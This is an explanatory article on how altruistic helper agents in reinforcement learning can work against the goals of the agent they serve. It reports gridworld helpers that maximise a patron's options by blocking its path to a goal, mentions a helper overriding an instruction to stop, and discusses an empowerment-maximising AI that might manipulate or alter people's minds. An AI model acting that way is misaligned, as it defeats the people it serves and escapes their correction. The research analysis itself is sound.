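# Conflicts between a helper agent's altruism and the objectives of the agent it serves

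## What is an altruistic helper, and when does its help conflict with the patron's objectives?

An altruistic helper is an artificial agent whose purpose is to benefit another agent, its patron. The patron may be a person, a simulated person or another program, and the help may be anything from holding a door open to giving medical advice. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) describes an experiment with a helper and a patron, which it calls the "leader", on a small grid. The patron wants an apple at the end of a dead-end corridor and could fetch it without help. The helper can observe whether the apple is still there, but it has no information about what the patron wants. Its score rises with the number of different places the patron can reach in the next few moves, and very few can be reached from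 a dead end. Under some settings, the helper therefore stands at the entrance to the corridor, and because two agents cannot occupy one cell, the patron cannot get to the apple.

The helper is raising that score, as its designers trained it to do, but here raising the score doesn't help the patron get the apple.

### States, rewards and returns

This kind of grid is called a *gridworld*. It is a standard toy environment in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. A *state* is a full description of the world at one moment. In the corridor, it consists of each agent's position, whether the door is open and whether the apple is still there. An *action* is what an agent does in one time step, here moving to a neighbouring cell or staying put. A *reward* is a number that the agent receives after acting. The patron gets +1 for the apple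 and nothing for anything else. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action if the choice is random.

An agent's *return* is the sum of its rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, an apple five steps away counts for about 0.59 of an apple now, and one ten steps away for about 0.35. With γ at 0.1, an apple three steps away counts for 0.001. Because both the world and the policies can be random, comparisons use the *expected* return, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability.

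With one agent, such a world is a Markov decision process, called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action. With two agents, it becomes a *Markov game*. Both act at each step, their joint action moves the world to its next state, and each has its own reward function and discount factor. If $\pi_P$ and $\pi_H$ are the policies of the patron and the helper, the patron's expected return is $J_P(\pi_P, \pi_H)$, which depends on both policies. The helper can therefore ruin the patron's return without touching the patron or the apple, by changing what the patron's own moves lead to.

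### Three things that go by the name of altruism

Philosophers usually define altruism by its motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* calls an act altruistic in the weak sense if another's good is at least part of the motive, and in the strong sense if the agent acts despite expecting to lose by it. The entry makes two other points that also apply to machines: an altruist can be wrong about what benefits someone, and something can be good for a person who doesn't agree that it is. For example, a Stoic who denies that pain is bad for him may still be better off without it. Serving someone's good is therefore different from serving their aims.

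Papers on artificial agents mostly define altruism by the quantity the agent maximises rather than by its motives, but they disagree on which quantity.

The most literal way to make a helper altruistic is to give it the same reward as its patron. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a two-player Markov game, of a type later papers call an assistance game, in which a human and a robot receive identical payoffs. The reward function has a parameter θ that only the human observes. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it as it watches the human act. Its fixed objective is for the human to do well by the human's own reward function. A robot that instead adopted the human's tastes would learn from people's behaviour that coffee is rewarding in the morning and get coffee for itself. Because the payoffs are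 identical, the two parties' interests cannot conflict, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accordingly trace misalignment in AI entirely to the gap in information between them. Such a helper can still harm its patron, but only because it knows too little or plans badly.

Franzmeyer and colleagues leave the patron's reward out altogether and use a stand-in for the patron's good. Their helper maximises

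$$\sum_{t} \gamma_H^t \, C_P(s_t),$$

where $C_P$ is the patron's *choice*, roughly the number of different states it can reach within a fixed number of steps. (*Empowerment*, a related stand-in, measures how much an agent's actions determine its future states.) The attraction is easy to see, since goals are hard to state and hard to infer, while options are useful for most goals. But Franzmeyer and colleagues judge the result by the patron's reward, a quantity that appears nowhere in the helper's objective, and they say openly that stand-ins of this type come without strict guarantees. Here a helper can do its own job perfectly and leave the patron with nothing.

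Elsewhere altruism means giving other agents' rewards some weight against one's own. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, start from the utility function

$$u = \alpha \, r_{\text{self}} + (1-\alpha) \, r_{\text{other}},$$

in which an agent with α = 1 is completely selfish and one with α = 0 completely selfless, and then add a coefficient for disliking unequal rewards. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express the same range as an angle, from 0° for a selfish agent to 90° for an altruistic one. Both groups use Cleanup, a gridworld in which apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river, and cleaning earns no reward. Whoever cleans is paying for the others' apples. McKee and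 colleagues note that social preferences can lower an agent's own payoff in a single game, and their results show that altruism all round does not spread the gains evenly either. In Cleanup their all-altruist populations reached a mean collective return of about 564, where selfish populations ended slightly below zero, but a small share of the agents took most of it.

The agents in Cleanup have no patron. If an agent with such weights serves one, the "others" will include *bystanders*, agents in the same world whom the helper does not serve. By design, the helper will then sometimes give up part of the patron's return to increase theirs.

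### What counts as a conflict

A helper's policy conflicts with the patron's objectives when the patron's expected return is lower under that policy than under a stated alternative:

$$J_P(\pi_P, \pi_H) < J_P(\pi_P, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The alternative, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the *reference policy*. The patron's policy is the same on both sides of the comparison, so any difference comes from the helper. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) use a comparison of this form in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* to measure how helpers affect bystanders. They also hold the simulated humans' policies fixed, though they acknowledge that real people may adapt.

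The inequality compares averages. Wei and colleagues use a stricter test, under which one policy is better than another only if its expected return is at least as high from every state and higher from at least one. This test leaves many pairs of helpers unranked because each helper does better from different states. For example, one may do better when the patron starts near the apple, and the other when the patron starts far away.

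A larger difficulty is choosing the reference policy. The helper in the mouth of the corridor is in conflict with the patron when compared with an absent helper, because without a helper the patron would have walked straight to the apple. When it is compared with an idle helper, the answer depends on where the idle helper stands. An idle helper that stood in the corridor mouth from the start would have blocked the way just as well, so by that comparison the trained helper did no damage. A helper moving at random would presumably sometimes get in the way and delay the patron. The best possible helper can do no better here than an absent one, since the patron needs no help. Franzmeyer and colleagues have a companion grid in which the patron does need help, because the apple lies behind a door that stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. There, a helper that ignores the switch is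 no worse than an absent one but much worse than the best possible helper.

*When not to help* (2025) shows the same effect in a simulation of a person who receives advice from an AI over 100 time steps. The simulated person decided correctly 85% of the time with constant advice, 77% with no advice, and 91% when a planning algorithm timed the advice. Constant advice was therefore 8 percentage points better than none and 6 points worse than well-timed advice. Both comparisons are valid, but they answer different questions, and published studies use different baselines. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which trains helpers for a building task, compares each of them with the human model building alone. Yang and colleagues suggest a helper that acts at random as a baseline. Franzmeyer and colleagues, in a game of tag, compare their helpers with no helpers, random helpers, and helpers trained directly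 on the patron's reward.

Of these reference points, the idle helper needs the most care. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) studies baselines for a related problem, how to penalise an agent for needless disruption. In its example of a car on a winding road, doing nothing means not steering, so the default outcome is a crash, and the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car because the crash would have spilt it too. A badly chosen baseline can also create a conflict once it is part of the agent's own objective. In one of the paper's gridworlds, the agent has to reach a goal cell while a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry human. Agents penalised for any loss of reachable states compared with the starting state took the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi can't be undone. Agents whose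 penalty instead used a comparison with doing nothing left the dish alone, since the human would have eaten it anyway.

Whether help conflicts with the patron's objectives also depends on what the patron's return includes. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) analyzes a treatment decision with three possible conditions. Without AI, the decision-maker pays for diagnostic information before acting. When an AI signal identifies the severe condition perfectly, further diagnosis is no longer worth its cost, so the decision-maker stops buying it. The signal raises utility net of diagnostic costs but lowers the gross utility of the decisions by about 17.6%. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) makes the more general point that whether an event harms someone depends heavily on the utility function and on the default value used for comparison.

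Even with the reference and the payoff settled, an expected return can hide a loss. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, imagine a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, so the inequality above treats them the same. But the second treatment kills some people who would have lived without it, amounting to 10% of all patients, while the first kills no one. Richens and colleagues prove that the difference in expected utility between an action and the default is always expected benefit minus expected harm, which here is 0.3 − 0 for the first treatment and 0.4 − 0.1 for the second. They propose subtracting the harm again with an extra weight λ, so that a patron can express a stronger objection to being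 hurt by the helper than to being left unhelped. The plain definition of conflict cannot represent that preference, and it is fair to count this as a defect.

### A mistake or a trade-off

Suppose a helper can choose among three policies, each scored by the expected return of the patron and then of one other agent. Policy A gives (10, 0), B gives (8, 6) and C gives (6, 5). With A as the reference, B and C both conflict with the patron's objectives, since 8 and 6 are less than 10. But they call for different reactions, because C is worse than B for both agents.

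C is a mistake because B is better for both the patron and the other agent (economists would say that B Pareto-dominates C). If the patron gets a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and the other agent gets the remainder, B scores 6 + 2*w* and C scores 5 + *w*, so B is ahead whatever the weight. Choosing between A and B involves a trade-off. A scores 10*w*, which is higher than B's score only when *w* is above 0.75. Somebody has to decide how much the other agent counts, however competent the helper is.

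An apparent trade-off may still be a mistake, depending on which policies are available. If someone finds a policy that gives (10, 6), there was no reason to choose either A or B. Yang and colleagues call an action a "local tradeoff" when it raises the patron's empowerment and lowers the bystander's, both relative to the reference helper. An action can fit that description even if another action would have given the patron the same gain without making anyone worse off. The blocked corridor is more simply a mistake, because no other agent gains anything from the patron's loss.

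A helper's altruism can conflict with its patron's objectives in five ways. The helper may measure the patron's good wrongly, for example by counting the cells the patron can reach when the patron needs one particular cell. It may infer the patron's goal incorrectly and clear the path to the wrong door. It may override an instruction to stop, acting on its own estimate of what is best. It may care about others too, and give up some of the patron's return to help a bystander. Or it may change how the patron behaves, as when a patron that always has help stops practising and does worse without it.

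## Why can keeping the patron's options open work against its goal?

A helper that doesn't know which cell the patron needs can still try to keep as many cells as possible within the patron's reach. Franzmeyer and colleagues take this idea from the debate about *instrumental convergence*, the hypothesis that agents with very different goals will pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying alive or gathering resources, because these help with almost anything. AI safety researchers usually see this as a danger, since a machine that gathers resources for its own ends may do harm in the process. But if nearly every agent needs the same intermediate things, a helper can also supply them without knowing what they are for. Franzmeyer and colleagues speculate that the ability to reach many future states is one of the most general of these things. It requires staying alive, for example, because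 a dead agent stays in one state forever.

Whether this works depends partly on what counts as an option, and there are several ways to count.

### Choice and empowerment

Let $S_{t+n}$ be the patron's state *n* steps from now, where *n* is the horizon. It is a random variable, because the patron's moves and the world may both be random. *Discrete choice* is the number of values it can take with positive probability:

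$$DC^n(s_t) = \left|\,\text{range}(S_{t+n} \mid s_t)\,\right|$$

Every reachable state counts once, however unlikely it is. *Entropic choice* takes the probabilities into account by using the Shannon entropy of the same variable, a measure of how unpredictable it is:

$$EC^n(s_t) = H(S_{t+n} \mid s_t) = -\sum_s p(s)\,\log_2 p(s)$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability that the patron is in state *s* after *n* steps, and the result is in bits. Eight equally likely states give 3 bits. If the patron ends up in one of the eight 93% of the time and in each of the others 1% of the time, the figure drops to about 0.56, although discrete choice is still 8. *Immediate choice* looks a single step ahead and is just the entropy of the patron's policy $\pi_P$ in the current state:

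$$IC(s_t) = H(\pi_P(a \mid s_t))$$

Empowerment is older. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) as a general-purpose utility function for an agent acting on its own behalf. They treat the agent's actions as messages sent through the world to its own sensors, and define empowerment as the capacity of that channel. Later work often puts the future state in place of the sensor reading, which gives

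$$\mathcal{E}^n(s_t) = \max_{\omega}\,\left[\,H(S_{t+n} \mid s_t) - H(S_{t+n} \mid A^n, s_t)\,\right]$$

where $A^n$ is a sequence of *n* actions and $\omega$ is a probability distribution over such sequences. The subtracted term is the part of the future that stays unpredictable even to someone who knows what the agent did. Suppose the patron stands on ice and slides to one of eight cells at random, whatever it does. Its discrete choice is 8 and its entropic choice 3 bits, but its empowerment is zero. A helper that maximises either version of choice could therefore push its patron onto the ice.

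In simple worlds the measures largely agree. Entropic choice can't exceed the logarithm of discrete choice, and equals it when all reachable states are equally likely. Immediate choice equals one-step entropic choice if every action leads with certainty to a different state. In a deterministic world the subtracted term in the empowerment formula vanishes, and Franzmeyer and colleagues show that empowerment then equals entropic choice, provided that $\omega$ is the patron's own policy. But the full definition maximises over $\omega$, and the best $\omega$ makes all reachable states equally likely. In a deterministic grid, empowerment under the full definition is therefore the logarithm of the number of states the patron could reach, and entropic choice is lower unless the patron's own policy also makes those states equally likely.

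The measures require the helper to know different things. For discrete and entropic choice, it needs the probabilities of the patron's next state from each state, which depend on the helper's own position. It can estimate these probabilities by counting the transitions it observes. Franzmeyer and colleagues then apply the resulting table *n* times, assuming that the helper stays put. Without this assumption or a similar one, the helper could raise its score by moving around, because the state includes both agents' positions. Immediate choice needs only an estimate of how the patron acts in the current state. Empowerment needs much more, because the helper must have a list of the patron's possible actions and a simulator in which to try sequences that the patron never performs. Maximising over $\omega$ is also often infeasible in large worlds.

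Unlike empowerment, which depends on what the patron could do, the measures that take less compute depend on what it actually does, so a patron that knows what it wants scores badly. A patron that picks evenly among five moves has an immediate choice of 2.32 bits, while one that makes the right move 96% of the time, and each of the others 1% of the time, has 0.32 bits. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the patron is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that it chooses better moves with higher probability. Such a patron picks evenly among its moves whether they are all equally good or all equally useless. If the helper permanently put the goal out of reach and the patron's policy adjusted to that, immediate choice would rise to its maximum. In their main experiments, they largely prevent this by training the patron beforehand and freezing its policy, but the measure itself does not rule it out.

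### From most goals to this patron

Written out in steps, the argument for maximising options runs as follows.

1. The patron has some reward function, which the helper doesn't know, and it acts well by that function.
2. For most reward functions, acting well means preferring states with more options to states with fewer.
3. So this patron probably prefers states with more options.
4. So a helper that gives the patron more options will probably raise its return.

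*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2019) proves the claim about most reward functions. In a small example, an agent can go left through a lobby into room A, or right through another lobby into either room B or room C, and it stays in the room it enters. The rooms are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and nothing else is worth anything. A is the best room in two of the six possible orders, so going right is optimal in the other four. The proof pairs the cases up: whenever left is better, swapping A's reward with that of a room on the right makes right better. The side with more options is therefore better in at least half of all such rearrangements.

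Turner and colleagues also define a quantity they call POWER, which is the average over reward functions *R* of how well an optimal agent could do from a state:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\right]$$

$V^*_R$ is the best achievable expected return from *s* under *R*, and subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the starting state itself. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates their theorem in terms of an observer's beliefs. Suppose the futures available from one state include a copy of those available from another. Then, whatever the observer believes about the reward, at least as many relabellings of the states make the first state more powerful as make the second more powerful. This holds for every discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1.

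That theorem is about rearrangements of rewards, but the helper has only one patron. In the three-room case, the patron may have one of the two arrangements, out of six, that make A its best room. Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that no particular agent is guaranteed to pursue more choice, and base their case on what happens in expectation, all else being equal. But even in expectation, their reasoning supports adding options, not steering the patron towards places that already have many. Suppose the helper blocks the way left, so that the patron has to go right, where there are more options. In two of the six arrangements, the patron loses its best room. In the other four, a patron that acts well gains nothing, because it would have gone right anyway. If the helper instead unlocks a fourth room, such a patron is never worse off and sometimes better off. A helper that maximises the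 number of states reachable from wherever the patron is will both add options and steer the patron towards them.

A helper that relies on counting the patron's options also ignores evidence about the patron's goal. Before the patron moves, a helper that knows nothing about the goal might reasonably put the chance that it is A at one in three. Once a patron that acts well has set off to the left, that chance is one. The option count stays the same because it includes no estimate of the goal for the helper to update.

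The theorem also requires that the agent can reach each set of futures only by making the corresponding first move, and a dead-end corridor doesn't meet this condition. A patron that walks into a corridor can walk out again, so over a long enough period it can reach the same cells whether it goes in or stays out. The corridor offers fewer options only because the helper counts just a few steps ahead.

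Real goals are also not spread over states as evenly as the relabellings are. If people leave apples at the ends of corridors more often than in the middle of rooms, a well-informed observer's beliefs belong to the minority of relabellings, and what holds for the majority is irrelevant. The argument also assumes that the patron acts well, but people often don't, and an extra option can give them another way to go wrong.

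### A room and a corridor

The effect of the horizon is visible in a grid small enough to count by hand. The grid is a 5-by-5 room with a dead-end corridor, three cells long, leading off the middle of one side. The patron's apple is in the corridor's last cell. At each step the patron moves one cell up, down, left or right, or stays put, and it can't enter the helper's cell.

At horizon 2, the patron can reach 13 cells (3.70 bits) from the centre of the room but only 3 (1.58 bits) from the end of the corridor, where its goal is. By this measure, moving from the centre to the goal reduces the patron's options by more than half.

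Suppose the patron sets off from the centre towards the apple while the helper either waits in a far corner or stands in the corridor's first cell. If the helper is in the corridor, the patron walks up to it and gets no further. For both cases, the table gives the number of cells within two moves of the patron after each of the patron's steps.

| Steps taken by the patron | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 and later |
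|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper in a far corner | 13 | 13 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Helper in the corridor's mouth | 13 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Blocking loses the helper a little at first, because its body takes up a cell that the patron could have used. After that, the helper gains 6 cells a step for as long as the patron would have sat with its apple. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on the helper's discount factor. At 0.7, blocking raises the discounted total by about 3.6. At 0.1, it lowers the total by about 0.12, because the helper gives almost no weight to anything beyond the next move. The break-even point is near 0.51, so a more patient helper can serve its patron worse.

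At horizon 9 the result is reversed. The longest walk in this grid, from the end of the corridor to a far corner, takes 9 moves, so the patron can now get from any cell to any other. A helper in a far corner occupies one of the 28 cells and leaves 27, or 4.75 bits. A helper in the corridor's mouth also cuts off the two cells behind it, which leaves 25, or 4.64 bits. Blocking therefore leaves the patron two fewer cells to reach at every step, whatever the discount factor. At horizon 7, a patron sitting with its apple can reach 22 cells, while one shut out of the corridor can reach 25, so a patient enough helper would still block. At horizon 8, the patron with its apple can reach 26 cells, one more than if it were shut out. In a bigger room the helper would need an even longer horizon.

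Even at horizon 9, the helper's reason for staying out of the way has nothing to do with the apple. It gains 0.11 bits by doing so, and would gain the same with two empty cells behind it. If it walks down the corridor and stands on the apple's cell, it takes up one cell, just as it does in the corner, so the patron can still reach 27. The two positions get the same score, even though the patron never eats if the helper is standing on the apple. A longer horizon corrects the mistaken idea that corridors are traps, but it doesn't make the apple's cell count for more than the other 27.

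### Goals that use options up

One could try to fix this by having the helper count "patron here, apple uneaten" and "patron here, apple eaten" as different states. The helper would also look 18 moves ahead, which is enough for the patron to fetch the apple from anywhere and then walk anywhere. With the helper in its corner, the patron can reach 53 states, 26 with the apple uneaten and 27 with it eaten. Standing on the apple now lowers the helper's score, because it puts all 27 "eaten" states out of reach. But once the patron eats the apple, only those 27 states are left and the score falls by almost one bit, so the helper scores best when the apple stays within reach and the patron never eats it.

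The same holds for any goal that the patron can't achieve and then undo. A spacecraft can move up, down or sideways in flight but can do very little once it has landed, so a copilot that maximises the pilot's options has a reason to prevent the landing. Assistance via Empowerment, an earlier method that gives a copilot a bonus for the pilot's empowerment, had this problem when the bonus was too high. Someone who pays for a submarine trip gets what they want even though they have very few options during the dive, and so does a protester who asks friends to tie her to a tree, which leaves her with even fewer.

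This objection is more fundamental than the one about unusual goals, because it also applies to patrons with typical goals. In the three-room case, a patron with any of the four orders that favour going right does so to enter one particular room and stay there, which leaves it with one state and zero bits. This is true even though these four orders seem to support the option-maximiser. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, describes agents that maximise average reward as navigating towards larger sets of potential final states. The options are valuable to such an agent because it will eventually choose one, but a helper that maximises the number of options has no term in its objective for that choice.

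Giving up options can also increase a person's power in the ordinary sense. Suppose the buyer and seller of a used car would each accept any price between $5,000 and $10,000. If the buyer can publicly and credibly bind himself to pay no more than $5,000, the seller's best response is to sell at that price. The commitment wins the buyer the negotiation, but a helper trying to keep as many prices open to him as possible would have talked him out of it, because it reduces the number of whole-dollar prices he can accept from 5,001 to one.

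### Cannell's case for empowerment, and the replies

Jacob Cannell's 2022 essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, posted on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, defends empowerment as an aim for very powerful AI. Cannell argues that people's values are complicated and will probably drift, so an AI that tried to learn them and pursue them into the far future would compound its errors. But people will need power to get whatever they turn out to value in the long run. He argues that as the planning horizon grows, the best plans for almost all reasonable utility functions converge on a single path, which empowerment estimates directly. An AI that empowers people today would therefore serve their long-term values without having to know what those are. In his view, this convergence also makes empowerment as robust as any proxy could be against *Goodhart's law*, the problem that a proxy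 stops tracking the goal it stands for once somebody optimises it hard.

Cannell's claim that the plans of nearly all agents merge into one is much stronger than the theorem Turner and colleagues prove. They compare two sets of futures at a time, under conditions on how the sets are related, and conclude that at least half of the rearrangements favour the larger set.

In a comment on the essay, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubted that an AI which maximised humanity's empowerment would be good to have. Such an AI, he wrote, would want him to accumulate resources and not spend them, and to *want* to live that way. He credited another commenter, Charlie Steiner, with a similar point. Byrnes also disputed the essay's psychology, arguing that people and animals do things out of curiosity or for fun long before they have any basis for knowing that this will make them more powerful, and that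 people want to have fun and not to suffer as ends in themselves. An AI with an empowerment objective would therefore want different things for people than they want for themselves.

Byrnes also described two ways an AI could leave a person with more resources. It could spend Monday gathering resources and hand them over on Tuesday, which would be good. Or it could spend Monday brainwashing the person into being hungrier for power, so that the person gathers resources more effectively from Tuesday on, which would be bad. Byrnes couldn't see how the empowerment formula would tell the two apart.

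In his reply, Cannell concedes that a long-term view favours saving and investing over spending. He proposes using a learned model of human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. He also considers matching the AI's discount rate to the human one, but warns that taking this too far would undo the convergence his argument depends on. As for the brainwashing, he answers that an AI more capable than people would get further by creating wealth for the person directly. That deals with the example, but it protects the person's values only while changing them is less efficient. Cannell accepts in his essay that human minds may eventually become the limit on human empowerment, and that the AI would then seek to alter some aspects of them, though he expects these changes to be in people's long-term interest.

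A different commenter raised the example of the hovering spacecraft. Cannell answered that hovering maximises only short-term empowerment. If the craft has limited fuel, a crash would kill the pilot, and the pilot would live for years after a safe landing, then the most empowering plan is to land. This answer is correct for the spacecraft, and it is the same correction that a longer horizon makes in the corridor. The longer horizon works here because landing leads to further options. It doesn't help a patron who has nothing left to do after reaching its goal, or one who wants to spend $100 on a good dinner.

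The learned model of short-term values is included to handle the dinner, but it would have to do more than that. Every long-term aim becomes a short-term one on the day the person acts on it, so the model would have to govern each decision to stop saving and spend. Including it is a larger concession than it seems, because counting options was attractive as a way to do without such a model.

In a later exchange with Byrnes, Cannell suggested another solution, putting a date on the objective. An AI built to maximise people's empowerment in 2048 would have no reason to care how they used it in 2049. Byrnes agreed that such an AI, if its goal stayed stable, would not have the specific problem he had raised. After the chosen date, the patron can use its options freely. Until then, the helper still has a reason to discourage any use that would leave the patron with fewer options on that date.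 Someone who knows roughly when the patron will want its apple also has to choose the date.

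## What did gridworld helpers do when they maximised the patron's options?

The blocked corridor comes from two experiments that Franzmeyer and colleagues ran with the same learning method and objective. In the Door scenario, the patron can't reach its apple unless the helper acts. In the Dead End scenario, the patron only needs the helper to leave it room to pass. Ideally, a helper that maximises options would help in the first and leave room in the second without knowing which scenario it is in. Whether it did so depended on two numbers its designers chose, the horizon and the discount factor.

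### Training the patron, then the helper

The patron learns first, by a standard method called *Q-learning*, while the helper moves at random. In Q-learning, an agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return it can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s*, and it corrects the estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

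Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new state and η is a small step size. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and one that includes the latest step. Once the estimates settle, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. In the Door scenario, the patron presumably learns that there is an apple worth fetching only because the randomly moving helper sometimes lands on the switch.

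Franzmeyer and colleagues then freeze the patron's policy and train the helper by the same rule. The helper observes both agents' positions, whether the door is open and whether the apple is still there. Its *r* is the patron's choice in the current state, so it gets no extra reward when the patron eats the apple.

To check the measure of choice by itself, they also let the patron wander the grid at random with no helper and computed its choice at every cell under all three definitions (discrete, entropic and immediate). The three maps looked similar. Choice was higher in open areas away from walls and lowest in the dead end, where the Dead End scenario puts the apple.

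### The door and the dead end

In the Door scenario, the patron starts on one side of a closed door and the helper on the other, where the switch is. The helper has to walk to the switch and stay there until the patron has gone through. In the Dead End scenario, the door is always open.

Franzmeyer and colleagues trained helpers with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7, and counted a run as a success if the patron got its apple. They compared these helpers with one trained on the patron's own reward and with Assistance via Empowerment, a method Du, Tiomkin and colleagues had proposed a year earlier in *AvE* (2020). The table gives the settings at which each kind of helper produced each outcome.

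| Helper's objective | Door: opened it | Door: left it shut | Dead End: stayed clear | Dead End: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patron's choice | Long horizon, high discount factor | Short horizon, low discount factor | Long horizon, high discount factor | Short horizon, high discount factor |
| Assistance via Empowerment | Horizon 3 | Horizons 1 and 12 | Horizon 1 | Horizons 3 and 12 |
| Patron's own reward | Always | Never | Always | Never |

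A helper given the patron's reward (bottom row) succeeded in both scenarios, so the grids are easy enough to learn. When a helper blocks the corridor, the cause is therefore its objective rather than a failure to learn.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also attribute the blocking to the objective, which, as in the 5-by-5 room, rewards a patient helper with a short horizon for keeping the patron out of the corridor. They say a large enough horizon and discount factor prevent this. They compare tuning these values to tuning the "temperature" in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which sets how much an agent gains by acting unpredictably. The outcome was the same whether the helper maximised discrete or entropic choice.

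A high discount factor helped or harmed the patron depending on the horizon. In the Door scenario, the helper has to walk to the switch before the patron gains anything, so at a discount factor of 0.1 it has hardly any reason to set off. But a high discount factor combined with a short horizon makes blocking the corridor worthwhile for the helper. A designer who lowered the discount factor to stop the blocking would probably get a helper that leaves the door shut.

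Assistance via Empowerment had no setting that worked in both grids. At horizon 1 its helper stayed out of the corridor but didn't open the door, at horizon 3 it opened the door but blocked the corridor, and at horizon 12 it failed in both. The last result is odd because the other helper succeeded by looking further ahead, and the two measures should largely agree in a deterministic grid. Sampling may be part of the reason. Du and colleagues estimate empowerment in their own gridworld by trying random sequences of moves, and a random sequence of 12 moves tends to end only about three cells from where it began. Distant cells rarely turn up in the sample, so the estimate can miss many of the options that a longer horizon should add. This is a guess, but a bigger sample could test it.

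Franzmeyer and colleagues got the same outcomes whether the patron had stopped learning or was trained together with the helper. This comparison matters because a patron that can still learn might find a way round the helper or give up on the apple. Freezing the patron's learning is therefore unlikely to have produced the results, at least in these two grids. The comparison tells us less about people, who can ask a helper to move.

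### Foraging and tag

Computing how likely the patron is to be in each state 12 steps from now is practical in a small grid but takes a lot of computation in anything larger. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore switched to immediate choice, the entropy of the patron's next move, for their two bigger games. They also dropped the comparison with Assistance via Empowerment because it would have taken too much computation.

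The first game is level-based foraging, a standard test of cooperation in which two agents must stand on different sides of an apple at the same time to collect it. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained two agents with a shared reward for each apple, using deep Q-learning, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. They then froze one agent as the patron and replaced the other with an untrained helper. The helper's only reward at each step was the patron's immediate choice, so it got no reward for apples.

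Before training the helper, the researchers tested whether immediate choice rose and fell with the patron's success. Over 100 episodes, the patron's average immediate choice was substantially higher with a cooperative partner than with one that moved at random. So the measure carried some information about the patron's reward, even though the reward wasn't built into it. The reason for this in this game isn't clear. It may be that a patron waiting beside an apple for a partner who doesn't come has only one sensible thing to do, and collecting the apple frees it to do others.

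Franzmeyer and colleagues trained a helper to maximise the patron's options and scored it by how many apples the patron collected. The helper did about as well as a partner trained explicitly to cooperate.

The other game is tag, played in a continuous space where pursuers try to catch the patron. The patron loses reward each time they catch it and for leaving the arena. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained the pursuers and the patron, fixed their policies, and then added three helpers whose reward was the patron's immediate choice, with a small penalty for leaving the arena. The helpers could see everyone, but neither the patron nor the pursuers could see them. The helpers learned to protect the patron from the pursuers.

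The pursuers caught the patron less often when helpers maximised its options than when there were no helpers, when helpers acted randomly, or when helpers were trained only to stay inside the arena. They also caught it less often than when helpers were trained with a penalty for each catch. This is surprising at first glance, because the patron's options are only a proxy for its good, while the penalty measures it directly.

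Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in how often each helper learns something. The penalty for a catch is *sparse*. A helper that has just forced a pursuer to swerve gets the same zero as one drifting at the far end of the arena, and it has to work out from rare penalties which of its earlier moves made a difference. Immediate choice is *dense*, because it changes from step to step. When a pursuer closes in, a patron that plays well has only one or two good ways to run, so the entropy of its next move is low. When the patron has space around it, many moves are about equally good and the entropy is high. A helper that gets between the pursuer and the patron therefore raises its own reward straight away.

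If this is right, the result reflects how well the helpers learned and is little evidence of which objective is better. A helper that perfectly minimised catches could not, by definition, allow more of them than one that perfectly maximised choice. The helpers with the penalty did worse because they were still far from the best policy when training ended. A fairer comparison would give them a dense signal too, such as the distance between the patron and the nearest pursuer.

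Tag also suits the option-maximiser about as well as any game could, because the patron is trying to avoid being cornered, and immediate choice comes close to measuring that. Foraging suits it because the patron's goals come one after another, so reaching one doesn't end the game. Neither game contains anything like an apple in a dead end. This matters because immediate choice looks only one step ahead, and a short horizon was one of the two conditions that led the helper to block the corridor. A longer horizon fixed the problem in the small grid, but Franzmeyer and colleagues gave that up to handle the larger games.

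In both games, the experiments also computed immediate choice from the patron's actual policy, so that errors in estimating the policy would not affect the results. This is reasonable for testing the objective, but a helper with a human patron would have to estimate the policy from the person's behaviour, which would make its reward noisier.

### Moving blocks out of the way

Du and colleagues started from a different worry. Most assistive systems try to work out the patron's goal, and a system that gets the goal wrong may get in the way. They proposed to leave the goal out and add the patron's empowerment to whatever else the helper is supposed to care about:

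$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c \cdot \mathcal{E}_{\text{patron}}$$

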